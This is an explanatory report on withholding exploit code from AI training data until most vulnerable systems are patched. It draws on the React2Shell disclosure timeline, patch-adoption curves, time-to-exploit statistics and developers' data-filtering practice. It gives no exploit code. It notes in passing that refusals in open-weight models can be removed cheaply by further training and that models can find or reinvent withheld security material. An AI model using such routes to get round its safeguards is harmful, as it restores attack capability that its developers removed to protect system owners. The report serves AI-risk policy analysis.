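# Withholding exploit code from AI training data until systems are patched

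## What is the proposal, and where does it come from?

One proposal is that AI developers leave exploit code out of a model's training data while it still works against most of the systems it targets. Exploit code is a program that uses a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should forbid. Once enough owners have installed the fix, developers would let the code back into the training data for later models. Exploit code for flaws that nearly everyone fixed long ago would stay in the data throughout. Much of a language model's training data is copied from the public web, where security researchers publish exploit code to show that a flaw is real and to let defenders test their own machines, but attackers read the same pages.

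### How a vulnerability becomes public

Usually, someone who finds a software flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, who writes a patch and publishes it with a description of the flaw. The flaw also gets a CVE identifier, which is a public reference number. Security professionals call the flaw a zero-day before publication and a known vulnerability, or n-day, afterwards. Each system remains vulnerable until its owner installs the patch, and in the meantime attackers can use the published description too.

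In late 2025, React2Shell went through this sequence in two weeks. The flaw (CVE-2025-55182) was in React, a very widely used toolkit for building websites, and it let outsiders run commands on an affected server without logging in. It was rated 10.0, the highest possible severity score.

- November 29, 2025: Lachlan Davidson reported the flaw privately to Meta, the company where React began, as he recounts on his page *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025).
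- December 3: React and Vercel, the company behind the related Next.js framework, released the patch and disclosed the flaw. Within hours the network company Cloudflare was seeing scans and attempted attacks, according to Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief*.
- December 4: Working exploit code from another researcher began to circulate, about 30 hours after disclosure by Davidson's count. The security vendor Rapid7 confirmed that it worked, as Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) records.
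- December 5: Davidson published his own proofs of concept. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, the KEV catalog.
- December 11: The React team announced two more vulnerabilities, less severe than the original. As React (2025) explained, researchers had found them while trying to get around the new patches. Owners who had already updated had to update again.
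- December 12: More than 165,000 internet addresses were at risk and over half were still unpatched, by a count from the monitoring group Shadowserver that appears in ThaiCERT's *React2Shell vulnerability crisis escalates* (2025). CISA had moved its patching deadline forward to that day from late December. The security vendor Palo Alto Networks had confirmed more than 50 compromised organizations.

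The rest of this report uses two quantities from this timeline. The first is the unpatched share, S(a), the fraction of affected systems still vulnerable a days after a stated starting date. By Shadowserver's figure, S(9) was above one half, counting from the patch. The second is time-to-exploit, the number of days from disclosure or patch to the first known attack. It was zero by Cloudflare's observations. *CVE-2025-55182*, from Bitsight, another security vendor, dates the first exploitation attempts to December 5, which makes it two. Each company sees only the traffic that reaches its own sensors, so the earlier date is the better guide to when attacks began.

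The attacks came from more than one group. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's computer emergency team JPCERT/CC, describes a single victim that several attackers broke into within a short period. The results included a defaced website.

### What a data filter does, and when

Pretraining is the first large stage in making a language model. The developer assembles a training snapshot, a fixed collection of data gathered up to a certain date, and the model learns to predict each next fragment of text in it. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next fragment slightly more likely. Later stages, called post-training, turn the model into a usable assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training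 makes successful attempts more likely.

Data filtering removes unwanted text before a model is trained. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, used a classifier (a smaller model that sorts documents) to find and remove harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained new models on the rest. A project described by the University of Oxford applied a keyword list and then a classifier, and removed around 8–9% of the dataset. Classifiers can also select text to train on. *RedSage* (2026) describes one that extracts cybersecurity text from a general web collection of about 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) to train a security model. Developers therefore already know how to find security text in bulk.

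Timing is a difficulty for the proposal because a filter takes effect only when a developer trains a model on the filtered data. A trained model doesn't store a page of exploit code as a separate document that someone could remove. Whatever it learned from the page is spread across its parameters and mixed with what it learned from everything else. Deleting the page from the snapshot after training, or putting it back, doesn't change the model.

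For the same reason, every snapshot is already a crude filter by date. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, has a training cutoff of October 2023. *Revisiting Vulnerability Patch Localization* (2025) uses this cutoff to test the model on 25 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024, which cannot have been in its training data. The model still did well at matching those vulnerabilities to their patches, using a general understanding of code. Matching patches is very different from attacking a server, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model lacks an ability because the relevant material was missing from its training data.

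The case for filtering is stronger for open-weight models than for hosted ones, where training the model to refuse and monitoring its use may be enough. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, so its developer cannot recall or update the copies. Users can often remove refusals with little computing by training the model further. Undoing a filter usually takes considerably more, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body. However, the institute also found that filtered biological models do not necessarily withstand such training.

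### The rule

For a vulnerability v, let t be the date of its patch and let S(a) be its unpatched share a days after t. A developer freezes a training snapshot on date T. The rule needs one number, a threshold θ between 0 and 1:

- If S(T − t) > θ, leave exploit code for v out of the snapshot.
- If S(T − t) ≤ θ, keep it in.

Exploit code for v stays out of training data during a window that closes on the first day that S falls to θ. The code is re-admitted at the next snapshot after that day. A vulnerability with no patch counts as S = 1, so its exploit code stays out.

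A snapshot frozen on December 12, 2025, when more than half of the exposed systems were still vulnerable to React2Shell, would have included the exploit code published a week earlier. With θ = 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, the rule would remove that code from the snapshot. The next snapshot after the unpatched share dropped below a fifth would include it. The rule would have nothing to remove from a snapshot frozen on December 2, because no exploit code was public yet.

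At θ = 1 the condition never holds and the developer removes nothing, so a new model can learn last week's exploit code. At θ = 0 the code stays out until the last affected machine is patched or scrapped, which may never happen for popular software. Even with a moderate threshold, the window can stay open forever if owners abandon a fifth or more of the affected devices without updating them, because the curve then flattens out above θ. Setting a maximum length for the window would prevent this.

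Removing all offensive security text goes further than θ = 0, because it also removes tutorials, testing tools and accounts of old incidents, none of which depends on whether any particular machine is patched. The timed rule keeps those, along with advisories and the patches themselves, so defenders lose much less. Keeping them is also the rule's main weakness, because the rule withholds finished exploits but does little to limit a model's ability to write them. A model that keeps its general skill may be able to work out an attack from the patch alone, and the second round of React flaws showed how closely people study a new patch.

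Exploit details can also reach a snapshot before any public disclosure. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who works on open-source projects, described how this happens in a message that Greg (2026) answered on the Openwall security mailing list. Stanley wrote that researchers and maintainers now paste unpublished vulnerabilities into AI services, and that the operators of those services feed prompts back into training data. A filter that covers only web pages would miss these prompts.

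### Ben Moshe's argument for excluding security knowledge

Shay Ben Moshe clearly stated the broader idea of leaving cybersecurity out of training data in *On excluding dangerous information from training*, a post from about 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. Ben Moshe has a doctorate in mathematics and a background in cybersecurity research. He argued that AI developers should consider excluding information that enables cyberattacks or biological weapons from their most advanced models. He expected this to reduce deliberate misuse and the harm a misaligned model could do, and he thought it would make a good first test for regulating training data. He did not claim it would solve alignment or do much about superintelligence.

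He proposed excluding specific vulnerabilities and exploits, "e.g. all CVEs", along with general classes of vulnerability, attack techniques, the protections that attackers have to get past, and hacking tools. He thought a classifier could easily detect this material, and that missing some would be acceptable because models of the time needed to see something many times to learn it. He expected few legitimate users to notice the loss, and thought those who did could train their own narrow models.

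Ben Moshe acknowledged that a capable enough model could look up the missing information online or reinvent it, but he expected this to happen later than the risks he was worried about. Models now routinely search the web and work as agents, so his argument that filtering buys time is weaker for any model with an internet connection.

The first objection in the comments was that a model that knows nothing of security will write insecure code even in ordinary programming, and people will put that code on the internet without a competent review. Ideally the model would warn users and they would turn to a better tool, but the commenter expected many to be in a hurry and ignore the warning. Other people would be harmed too, since criminals add hijacked servers to their networks and use them against others.

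Ben Moshe replied that writing safe code and attacking systems require quite different knowledge. Programmers need to know the common kinds of mistake and how to avoid them, and he agreed that this material should probably stay in, at least for models that write code. (This narrows the post, which had listed classes of vulnerability among the things to exclude.) He said most of the rest has no bearing on a programmer's daily work. He came closest to the timed rule when he said that knowing the specific vulnerabilities of the past few years is irrelevant to writing safe code but "does open the gate ...", meaning attacks on known vulnerabilities that owners have not yet patched. He conceded that models might need such examples because they learn inefficiently, but he expected the effect to be insignificant.

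Ben Moshe's argument is stronger on this point, because the objection applies to a filter that removes security as a subject. It has much less force against one that removes a few recent attack programs and leaves every explanation of how to avoid the underlying mistake. Ben Moshe also set aside the related question of whether examples of insecure code make a model's own code worse. *Taught by the Flawed* (2025) examines that question by building two sets of Python code, one complete and one cleared of flaws that an automated checker could find. The timed rule affects neither set, because it withholds programs that attack flawed code rather than the flawed code itself.

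His remark still falls short of a rule that withholds exploit code until systems are patched. "The past few years" refers to a flaw's age, but a flaw may be nearly gone after a month or still widespread after ten years. He also didn't propose a way to return withheld code to the training data.

### What developers have adopted so far

The closest practical parallel to the proposal dates from October 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed cyber-related data from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general coding tasks, as reported in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company removed this material from both the reinforcement-learning tasks and the mid-training data, a late portion of the general training text. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes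 the model as a post-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3, so it presumably retains any exploit code K3 learned in its original pretraining. On Moonshot's own test of writing exploits for recently disclosed vulnerabilities, the removal lowered the success rate from 90.5% to 81.0%.

Moonshot's policy does include a timing condition, but it depends on the abilities of other AI models rather than on whether anyone has installed a patch. The company's justification, as Maier summarizes it, is that closed models at least three months old are still better at hacking than K3.1 Pro, and that capability should spread gradually. A vulnerability could remain unpatched on most of the world's servers and still pass Moonshot's test, as long as closed models were already better at exploiting it.

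The other half of the idea comes from security practice. Under the customary 90-day disclosure policy, a researcher who finds a flaw gives the maker up to 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. React's maintainers went further and promised fuller details only after the fix had rolled out, but others were circulating working exploit code within 30 hours. In Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI*, a security expert named Anand argues that the 90-day period now protects nobody, because attackers with AI can analyze code so quickly. If he is right, withholding exploit code from training data has the same problem, at least against attackers who already have a capable model.

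No developer or researcher appears to have published or adopted a filter that withholds exploit code from training data until systems are patched and then allows it in. The proposal takes its classifier from work on weapons data, its waiting period from disclosure practice, and its focus on recent vulnerabilities from Ben Moshe's comment.

### What the rule depends on

Whether those parts work together depends on three things, all of them measurable.

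1. The training calendar. The filter acts on the day of the snapshot, but people use the model much later. With a release lag of six months and a service life of a year (invented figures), a model from the December 12 snapshot would stay in use until June 2027, still without the React2Shell code, whatever had happened to the unpatched share by then.
2. Attack timing. Withholding code can prevent only attacks that would come after the model's release. If most attacks on a vulnerability come in its first weeks, a model released six months later has little to do with them. A long tail of attacks would give the filter more to prevent.
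3. Patching speed. The patch-adoption curve, which is the graph of S(a) over time, determines how long each window lasts for a given θ. If owners patch within weeks, few vulnerabilities will be inside their window at any one snapshot and the filter will remove very little. If they take years, the list grows long and re-admission is rare.

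## How long do known vulnerabilities stay unpatched?

The largest recent dataset counts each vulnerability on each machine as one case. Companies had fixed about a third of cases a week after the US government listed the vulnerability as exploited, and about four-fifths after three months. After a year, 9% were still unfixed. The speed varies widely by product. Companies usually fix laptops and desktops within two weeks, but half of the fixes to one Cisco router operating system took more than seven months.

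### Why a curve says more than an average

The unpatched share S(a) is the fraction of initially vulnerable systems that are still unpatched a days after the patch is released. If 1,000 servers had a flaw on the day of the patch and 350 still have it 28 days later, S(28) = 0.35.

An average time to patch leaves out every system that nobody has patched, because such a system has no patching time to average. Suppose the owners of 100 servers patch 60 of them after ten days and never patch the other 40. The average time to patch is ten days, but the unpatched share, S(t), stays at 0.4 from day ten on. A developer who relied on the average would let the exploit code back into training data after ten days, while one who waited for S(t) to fall to a threshold of θ = 0.2 would never let it back.

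Data collection usually ends before every owner has patched, and some systems stop being observed even earlier. The standard way to handle this is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, from medical statistics. For each day i, n_i is the number of systems that are still vulnerable and under observation, and d_i is the number that owners fix that day. The estimate of S(a) is the product of (1 − d_i/n_i) over all days up to a. A system that leaves the data while still vulnerable counts in n_i only until it leaves.

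*The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), by Qualys, which sells software that scans companies' machines for vulnerabilities, shows how quickly companies fixed Follina (CVE-2022-30190), a flaw that let attackers run code through a Word document. The average affected company had about 400 vulnerable machines when the flaw became public. Of these, 79% were still vulnerable after a week, 57% after two weeks, 42% on day 23, about 16% on day 91 and about 4% after a year. The average time to fix a machine was 55 days, and on day 55 roughly 90 of the 400 machines were still vulnerable.

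The area under such a curve, multiplied by the number of machines, gives the total machine-days during which an attack could have worked. For Follina, about 70% of the machine-days after disclosure, calculated from Qualys' totals, came after day 23, when companies had already fixed more than half of the machines. The long period in which a minority of machines stay unpatched can therefore add more exposure than the first few weeks.

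### Four years of Qualys records

The most detailed curve comes from an analysis Qualys did for Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study of security incidents. It covers about 1.01 billion cases from Qualys' scanning records, all involving vulnerabilities in CISA's KEV catalog. Qualys divided the records into four years, each running from November 1 to October 31, and measured time from the day CISA added each vulnerability to the catalog.

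| Days after KEV listing | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 92% | 80% | 86% |
| 7 | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 280 | 19.8% | 8.7% | 6.4% | 9.7% |
| 364 | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |
| Cases (millions) | 68.7 | 120.8 | 295.8 | 527.3 |

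The day 0 row shows Qualys' counts of open cases divided by its totals. It is below 100% because some owners install a patch before CISA lists the vulnerability, and Qualys counts those cases as closed on day 0. The figures for the first cycle warrant some caution because CISA launched the catalog at that time and companies were only starting to use it.

The same Qualys report has a second curve for 2025, which uses the calendar year and covers only KEV vulnerabilities that Qualys describes as critical. On that curve, 63.0% of cases were open after a week and 11.9% after 90 days, compared with 20.6% at day 91 in the table. Qualys warns that the two ways of dividing the years produce slightly different figures, but this gap is larger than that, and the restriction to critical vulnerabilities may explain it. A threshold based on these data would be uncertain by several percentage points, even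 within one company's records.

### Why the curve rose again after 2024

Patching improved for two years after the first cycle, except for the first week in 2022–23. In 2024–25 it fell back to roughly its 2022–23 level.

Qualys attributes the reversal to volume, since the number of cases rose 78% in a year. Companies closed 480.2 million cases, up from 285.1 million, but the share they closed fell from 96.4% to 91.1%. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Saeed Abbasi (2026), who heads threat research at Qualys, argues that defenders did not slow down, because the median time from detection to closure stayed at nine days. Verizon also blames the growing number of vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The median organization had 16 KEV vulnerabilities to patch in 2025, up from 11 the year before, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard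 last year, making exploits the top entry point*.

The volume explanation is plausible, but the nine-day median is poor evidence for it because it covers only closed cases. The median would stay at nine days if staff kept fixing the easy machines promptly but left more of the difficult ones unpatched, a change that a survival curve should reveal.

About two-thirds of the first-week deterioration came from companies having fixed a smaller share of machines before CISA listed the vulnerabilities. The open share was 5.4 points higher in 2024–25 than in the previous cycle on the day of listing, and 8.1 points higher by day 7. Companies may have been too busy, as Qualys thinks. But CISA may also have listed vulnerabilities sooner after their patches came out, which would raise the open share even if no one patched more slowly. When Qualys counted from the day a company's scanner first detected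 the flaw, the share open after a week rose only slightly, from 58.3% to 60.2%.

That first-week figure has stayed near 60% in all four cycles. Verizon's report suggests that this may be close to a limit on how fast organizations can patch, since even at their best they fix only 30–40% of cases in the first week after detection. In IT Brew's *By the numbers*, Alex Pinto, the report's lead author, called faster patching "impossible" at current volumes. Tod Beardsley, who used to run a vulnerability response section at CISA, agrees in runZero's *Beyond bugs* (2026) that no sizeable company can fix every KEV vulnerability quickly with today's tools and processes. Both describe patching that depends on human approval and maintenance schedules, so more automation could shift the limit. With a threshold below 0.6, the filter's window would have lasted more than a week in every cycle so far.

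### Why published medians run from 9 to 87 days

News coverage in 2026 gave several medians for the time companies take to patch known exploited vulnerabilities. The figures differ mainly because they measure different things.

| Median | Source | What has to be fixed | Clock starts | Includes cases still open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days | Qualys | One flaw on one machine | First detection by the company's scanner | No |
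| 13 days | Qualys | One flaw on one machine | KEV listing | No |
| 43 days | Verizon | A vulnerability across an organization | Apparently detection | Probably not |
| 87 days | Moody's | A flaw visible from the internet | First detection from outside | Yes |

Including open cases raises the Qualys median from 13 days after KEV listing to about 18. The higher figure is where S(a) falls to one half on the 2024–25 curve, estimated by straight-line interpolation between day 7 and day 28.

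Verizon describes its 43 days as the median time to "full resolution", up from 32 days the year before. CyberScoop quotes the full report's phrase as "fully patched by detection". This most naturally means the time from when an organization detects the vulnerability to when it fixes the last affected machine. Verizon also found that organizations fully remediated only 26% of KEV vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38%. If both numbers describe the same set of vulnerabilities, the 43 days can only cover the ones that organizations fully fixed, because there is no median time for the whole set when fewer than half have been fully fixed.

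The 26% is consistent with Qualys' finding that companies closed 91.1% of cases, because an organization that has patched 99 of 100 machines has closed 99% of its cases without fully remediating the vulnerability. Suppose an organization has 14 affected machines and each has a 91% chance of being patched, independently of the others. The chance that all 14 are patched is 0.91^14, or about 27%. Machines in one organization are not really independent, so this is only a rough illustration of how far apart the two measures can be. The filter should use the share of machines patched, since attackers can use any unpatched machine even if the organization has patched the rest.

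The 87-day figure comes from *Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region*, which the credit rating agency Moody's published in April 2026. Moody's used two years of data on about 9,500 organizations, collected by its affiliate Bitsight, which scans internet-facing systems from outside. Half of the KEV cases that Bitsight found were no longer detected 87 days after it first saw them. The median was 59 days for vulnerabilities known to be used in ransomware attacks and 107 days for vulnerabilities outside the KEV catalog. Moody's counted a vulnerability as closed if Bitsight went 15 days without detecting it again, so some closures may be machines that owners moved behind a firewall or switched off instead of patching.

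Moody's repeated the 87-day figure in an October 2026 report but did not measure it again, and DIGIT's *Known Cyber Vulnerabilities Remain Exposed for 87 Days, Moody's Finds* (2026) correctly attributes it to the earlier research. Poireault's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (2026) wrongly counts the 87 days from disclosure. The April report counts them from first detection, and it notes that Bitsight usually needs days or even weeks after disclosure before it can detect a new vulnerability. The median from disclosure is therefore probably longer than 87 days.

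Moody's median is much longer than Qualys' even when both include open cases, probably because the two companies look at different machines. Qualys' software covers machines inside a company's network, including many laptops that update quickly. Bitsight covers only machines that face the internet, such as web servers and firewalls. A stranger with a copied exploit can reach those machines most easily, so the longer median may be more relevant to the filter.

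A fourth kind of figure measures the age of the flaws that are open on a given day, rather than how quickly flaws are patched. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) covers 1,293 customers of Detectify, another scanning company. Of the serious flaws open on the day of the count, 86% in the US and 97% in the Nordic countries were more than 90 days old. Zorz points out that a few long-lived problems can dominate such a snapshot. For example, if a team receives 100 flaws a month, fixes 95 of them within a week and ignores the other five, then after two years about three-quarters of its open flaws will be more than 90 days old.

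### How far products diverge

The curves above mix together products with very different patching habits. Qualys also examined 52 KEV vulnerabilities one by one. It chose them because it had complete records of when attacks on them began, so they lean towards famous flaws and are not a random sample. Its figures for some of them, in days to close, are:

| Product affected | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
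| Windows print service (SpoolFool) | 13 | 62 |
| Spring, a toolkit for Java web applications (Spring4Shell) | 49 | 266 |
| Jenkins, a tool for building software | 63 | 146 |
| Veeam, backup software | 116 | 196 |
| Oracle WebLogic, an application server | 125 | 242 |
| Cisco IOS XE, which runs business routers and switches | 232 | 263 |
| ActiveMQ, which passes messages between programs | 530 | 459 |

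For laptops, desktops and the programs on them, the medians were consistently under 14 days. Companies have software that installs those patches automatically. Patching a router or a backup server often means taking it offline, which requires approval and a maintenance slot. For Spring4Shell, half of the closures took 49 days or less, but a slow minority pulled the average up to nearly nine months.

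Tenable, a competitor of Qualys, found a similar ranking when it sorted KEV vulnerabilities by product type. According to its *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), development tools had the highest share of unpatched machines, followed by software that runs virtual machines and then remote management tools. In nearly every category, more than half of the machines were unpatched. That is far worse than the Qualys curve, but Tenable's figures are averages over product categories, so a rarely used product may count as much as Windows.

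Browsers are usually patched quickly because Chrome, Edge and Firefox download updates in the background and install them at the next restart. Phones also fetch updates themselves, but only while the manufacturer keeps making them, and Android phone makers often have to adapt Google's patches to their own models first. Some desktop programs take longer. WinRAR, a popular program for opening compressed files, does not update itself. Companies took 137 days on average to fix one of its flaws (CVE-2023-38831), and Qualys found about 15% of systems still vulnerable a year after disclosure.

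Devices past the end of support are the extreme case, because their makers no longer write patches for them. Let u be the fraction of affected devices that will never get a patch, and let F(a) be the unpatched share among the rest. Then

S(a) = u + (1 − u) × F(a).

S(a) therefore cannot fall below u until owners replace those devices, and if u is above θ, the window stays open until then. Moody's notes a related problem in factories, where updates may interrupt production and need extensive testing, and older systems may have no update available.

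How quickly a vulnerability is patched depends on who owns the system as well as on the product. Zorz reports that, among Detectify's customers, public bodies resolved only 8.3% of serious findings within 90 days of detection, while consumer goods companies resolved 46.2%. S(90) was therefore about 0.92 for public bodies and 0.54 for consumer goods companies. These figures cover all serious flaws that Detectify detected, exploited or not, so they are not directly comparable with the KEV figures. Even so, a vulnerability in software used mostly by governments could stay open far longer than the pooled curve suggests.

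### Biases in the data

Almost all of these figures describe organizations that pay someone to scan their machines. They mostly leave out home users and small businesses without a security team. Organizations that never look for vulnerabilities probably fix them more slowly than those that do, though home devices that update themselves are an exception. Moody's data partly avoid this problem because Bitsight can scan an organization from outside without its cooperation, but the data cover only organizations large enough to have a credit rating. Bitsight also tracks only about 35% of KEV vulnerabilities.

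Academic internet scans are a useful check because the researchers have no patching product to sell. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, a peer-reviewed study from 2014, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues scanned the million most popular websites for Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that encrypted much of the web's traffic. They estimated that 24–55% of the sites using encryption were vulnerable at disclosure. Two days later, 11% were still vulnerable. Patching leveled off after about two weeks, and 3% were still vulnerable almost two months after disclosure. Dividing by the initial share puts S(2) between 0.20 and 0.46, and S at two months between roughly 0.05 and 0.13. These sites were patched faster than the KEV curve shows, but they were popular and Heartbleed was front-page news. Both curves fall steeply and then flatten into a long tail.

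Qualys' curve can also understate the window because it starts at KEV listing, which may come weeks or months after the patch. The filter counts from the patch, so if CISA lists a vulnerability 60 days later, Qualys' figure for day 28 describes the filter's day 88. Covering only KEV vulnerabilities also makes the window look shorter. By February 2026 the catalog held 1,517 of the 315,354 published CVEs, and organizations fix these first, as the difference between Moody's 87 and 107 days shows. Exploit code exists for many vulnerabilities outside the catalog, and owners are probably slower to patch those.

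The long tail in the latest cycle is less certain than it looks. Qualys warns that vulnerabilities listed late in a cycle have been observed for less time, which it says can make the tail look slightly better than it is. Its counts suggest that the tail could also look worse than it is. Qualys reports 47.3 million cases open at day 364 and 47.1 million still open when observation ended, compared with 15.1 million and 10.7 million in the previous cycle. Cases from late 2025 seem to count as open at day 364 although Qualys had not yet observed them for a year, and owners may have fixed some of them since. Abbasi describes the 47 million as having no near-term path to closure, which is a stronger claim than the data can support.

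Abbasi recommends automated patching, which Qualys sells, and Tenable recommends its own platform. These commercial interests are a reason to trust the companies' counts more than their conclusions, and to prefer figures that have a clear starting date and include cases that are still unpatched.

### What "widely unpatched" could mean as a number

The table below gives the length of the window at four thresholds, in days after KEV listing. These lengths come from drawing straight lines between the points on Qualys's curves, and Qualys did not publish them.

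| Threshold θ | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21 | 19 | 13 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 277 | 89 | 64 | 99 |
| 0.1 | over 364 | 238 | 169 | 272 |
| 0.05 | over 364 | over 364 | over 364 | over 364 |

Taken literally, "most systems are still vulnerable" means a threshold of θ = 0.5. The window then lasts two or three weeks on pooled data, so at any snapshot the filter would remove only exploit code for the most recently listed vulnerabilities and for products that are patched unusually slowly. With a threshold of 0.05, the window stays open for more than a year in every cycle, which is close to permanent exclusion.

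A threshold of 0.2 is easier to defend than 0.1. The curve is so flat near 0.1 that an error of one percentage point in S(a) moves the end of the window by almost four weeks, compared with about two weeks just past 0.2. A threshold of 0.1 is also only one percentage point above the 9% of cases still open after a year, so a slightly worse year would keep the window open indefinitely. A reasonable working definition is therefore that a vulnerability is widely unpatched while more than a fifth of affected systems still have it. On the pooled data from the last three cycles, this gives a window of two to three and a half months after KEV listing.

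Even a small unpatched share can leave many machines at risk. The share of cases still open at day 28 fell from 44.6% in 2021–22 to 35.0% in 2024–25, but the number of open cases rose from 31 million to 184 million. Five percent of all Windows computers is many more machines than half the installations of an obscure server program. A developer could also withhold exploit code while more than a set number of systems remain vulnerable, but someone would then have to estimate the number of affected systems for each product.

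Whatever the threshold, a single window length would be wrong for most products. With a fixed window of 99 days, exploit code for Cisco IOS XE would return to the training data when well over half of the affected routers and switches were still vulnerable. Code for a typical laptop flaw would stay out for months after companies had fixed most of the machines. The developer could instead set a separate window for each broad class of product, such as personal computers, servers and network equipment, and review the windows each year as new curves come out. For internet-facing products, it could measure S(a) directly for each vulnerability, using outside scans like Shadowserver's count for React2Shell. Products past the end of support would still need a maximum window length.

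## When do attacks come, and when do they stop?

Attackers exploit many of the best-known vulnerabilities before anyone discloses them, and most of the others soon after disclosure. But in broader records, about three in ten newly exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 had been public for more than a year, and attackers still exploit one flaw from 1999. Nearly all of these figures come from companies that sell security products or services.

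### When the clock starts

Time-to-exploit is the time from a starting date to the first known attack. The starting date can be the day someone discloses the vulnerability, the maker releases a patch, or someone publishes exploit code. Time-to-exploit is negative if the attack comes before that date.

Time-to-exploit can differ by months depending on whether it is counted from disclosure or from the patch. In *Think Fast*, Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan (2020) studied 60 vulnerabilities from 2018 and 2019 for Mandiant, a security company that now belongs to Google. In 59% of cases the patch came out on the day of disclosure, but one Windows flaw became public in December 2018 and had no patch until May 2019. An attack 60 days after that disclosure would have a time-to-exploit of 60 days counted from disclosure and about −90 days counted from the patch. According to Unit 42's *The State of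 Exploit Development*, an older study from Palo Alto Networks, 80% of public exploits appeared before the matching CVE identifier did.

The date of the first attack is also uncertain, because researchers can only date the first attack that someone noticed and reported. Some attacks probably began earlier, so Metrick and colleagues consider their figures conservative.

### Why Mandiant's average fell below zero

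The best-known series is Mandiant's mean time-to-exploit, the average number of days from a patch's release to exploitation. It was 63 days in 2018–19, 32 in 2021–22 and 5 in 2023, according to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) gives −1 day for 2024. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) estimates −7 days for 2025 and concludes that attackers now routinely exploit vulnerabilities before a patch exists.

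A mean can fall below zero even when most attacks come after disclosure. According to Qualys' records, attackers had an exploit 110 days before disclosure for the WinRAR flaw described earlier. Suppose a sample contains this flaw and nine others, which attackers first exploited 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 10 days after disclosure. The mean is (−110 + 40) / 10 = −7 days, and the median is 3.5 days. Attackers first exploited a flaw in UnRAR, another program for opening compressed files, 70 days after disclosure. If that flaw replaces the 10-day one, the mean rises to −1 day and the median stays at 3.5 days.

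One case has less influence in Mandiant's data, which covered 112 vulnerabilities for 2024. Lowering the mean by six days would require cases to shift earlier by a combined 672 days, and four cases like the Windows flaw that attackers exploited 182 days before disclosure would be enough. The drop in the mean from −1 to −7 days could therefore come from a few very early attacks rather than a general acceleration.

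The longer fall, from 63 days, is too large to explain this way, and it doesn't come mainly from a surge in zero-days. Attackers had already exploited 58% of the vulnerabilities in the 2018–19 study before a patch existed. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) puts the share for 2023 at 70%, or 97 of 138. Google's count of exploited zero-days has shown no upward trend since then, with 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026). If the 58% in the earlier study contributed zero or less to the 63-day mean, the other 42% must have averaged at least 150 days, so a large part of the fall must come from vulnerabilities that attackers exploit only after a patch.

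Mandiant may have removed some of those long delays from the later figures. *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*, a secondhand account on prog.world, reports that the five-day mean for 2023 excludes 15 vulnerabilities with unusually long delays, and that including them would raise the mean to 47 days. Excluding extreme cases is reasonable for describing a typical attack, but it removes the evidence most relevant to a training filter, because a model released months after its snapshot can only contribute to late attacks.

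### Why other companies get different answers

Rapid7's figures for the third quarter of 2026 also suggest that attacks come very quickly. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company tracked 43 newly exploited vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The average time from disclosure to exploitation was three days, and 71% of the exploitation it tracked came within the first week. (No whole number out of 43 rounds to 71%, so that share probably covers a slightly different set.) Attackers could exploit 34 of the 43 without logging in or needing a user to do anything, which makes attacks easy to automate.

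VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities and exploits, keeps a broader list of exploited vulnerabilities than CISA's and measures delays from the date the CVE identifier was published. The table gives the delays in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), with percentages for 2025 calculated from the report's counts.

| First known attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
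| On or before CVE publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1–2 years after | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
| 2–4 years after | 117 (13%) | 37 (7%) |
| More than 4 years after | 111 (13%) | 55 (11%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

The median delay between publication and the first known attack was 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026. In both periods, about 60% of first known attacks came more than a month after publication.

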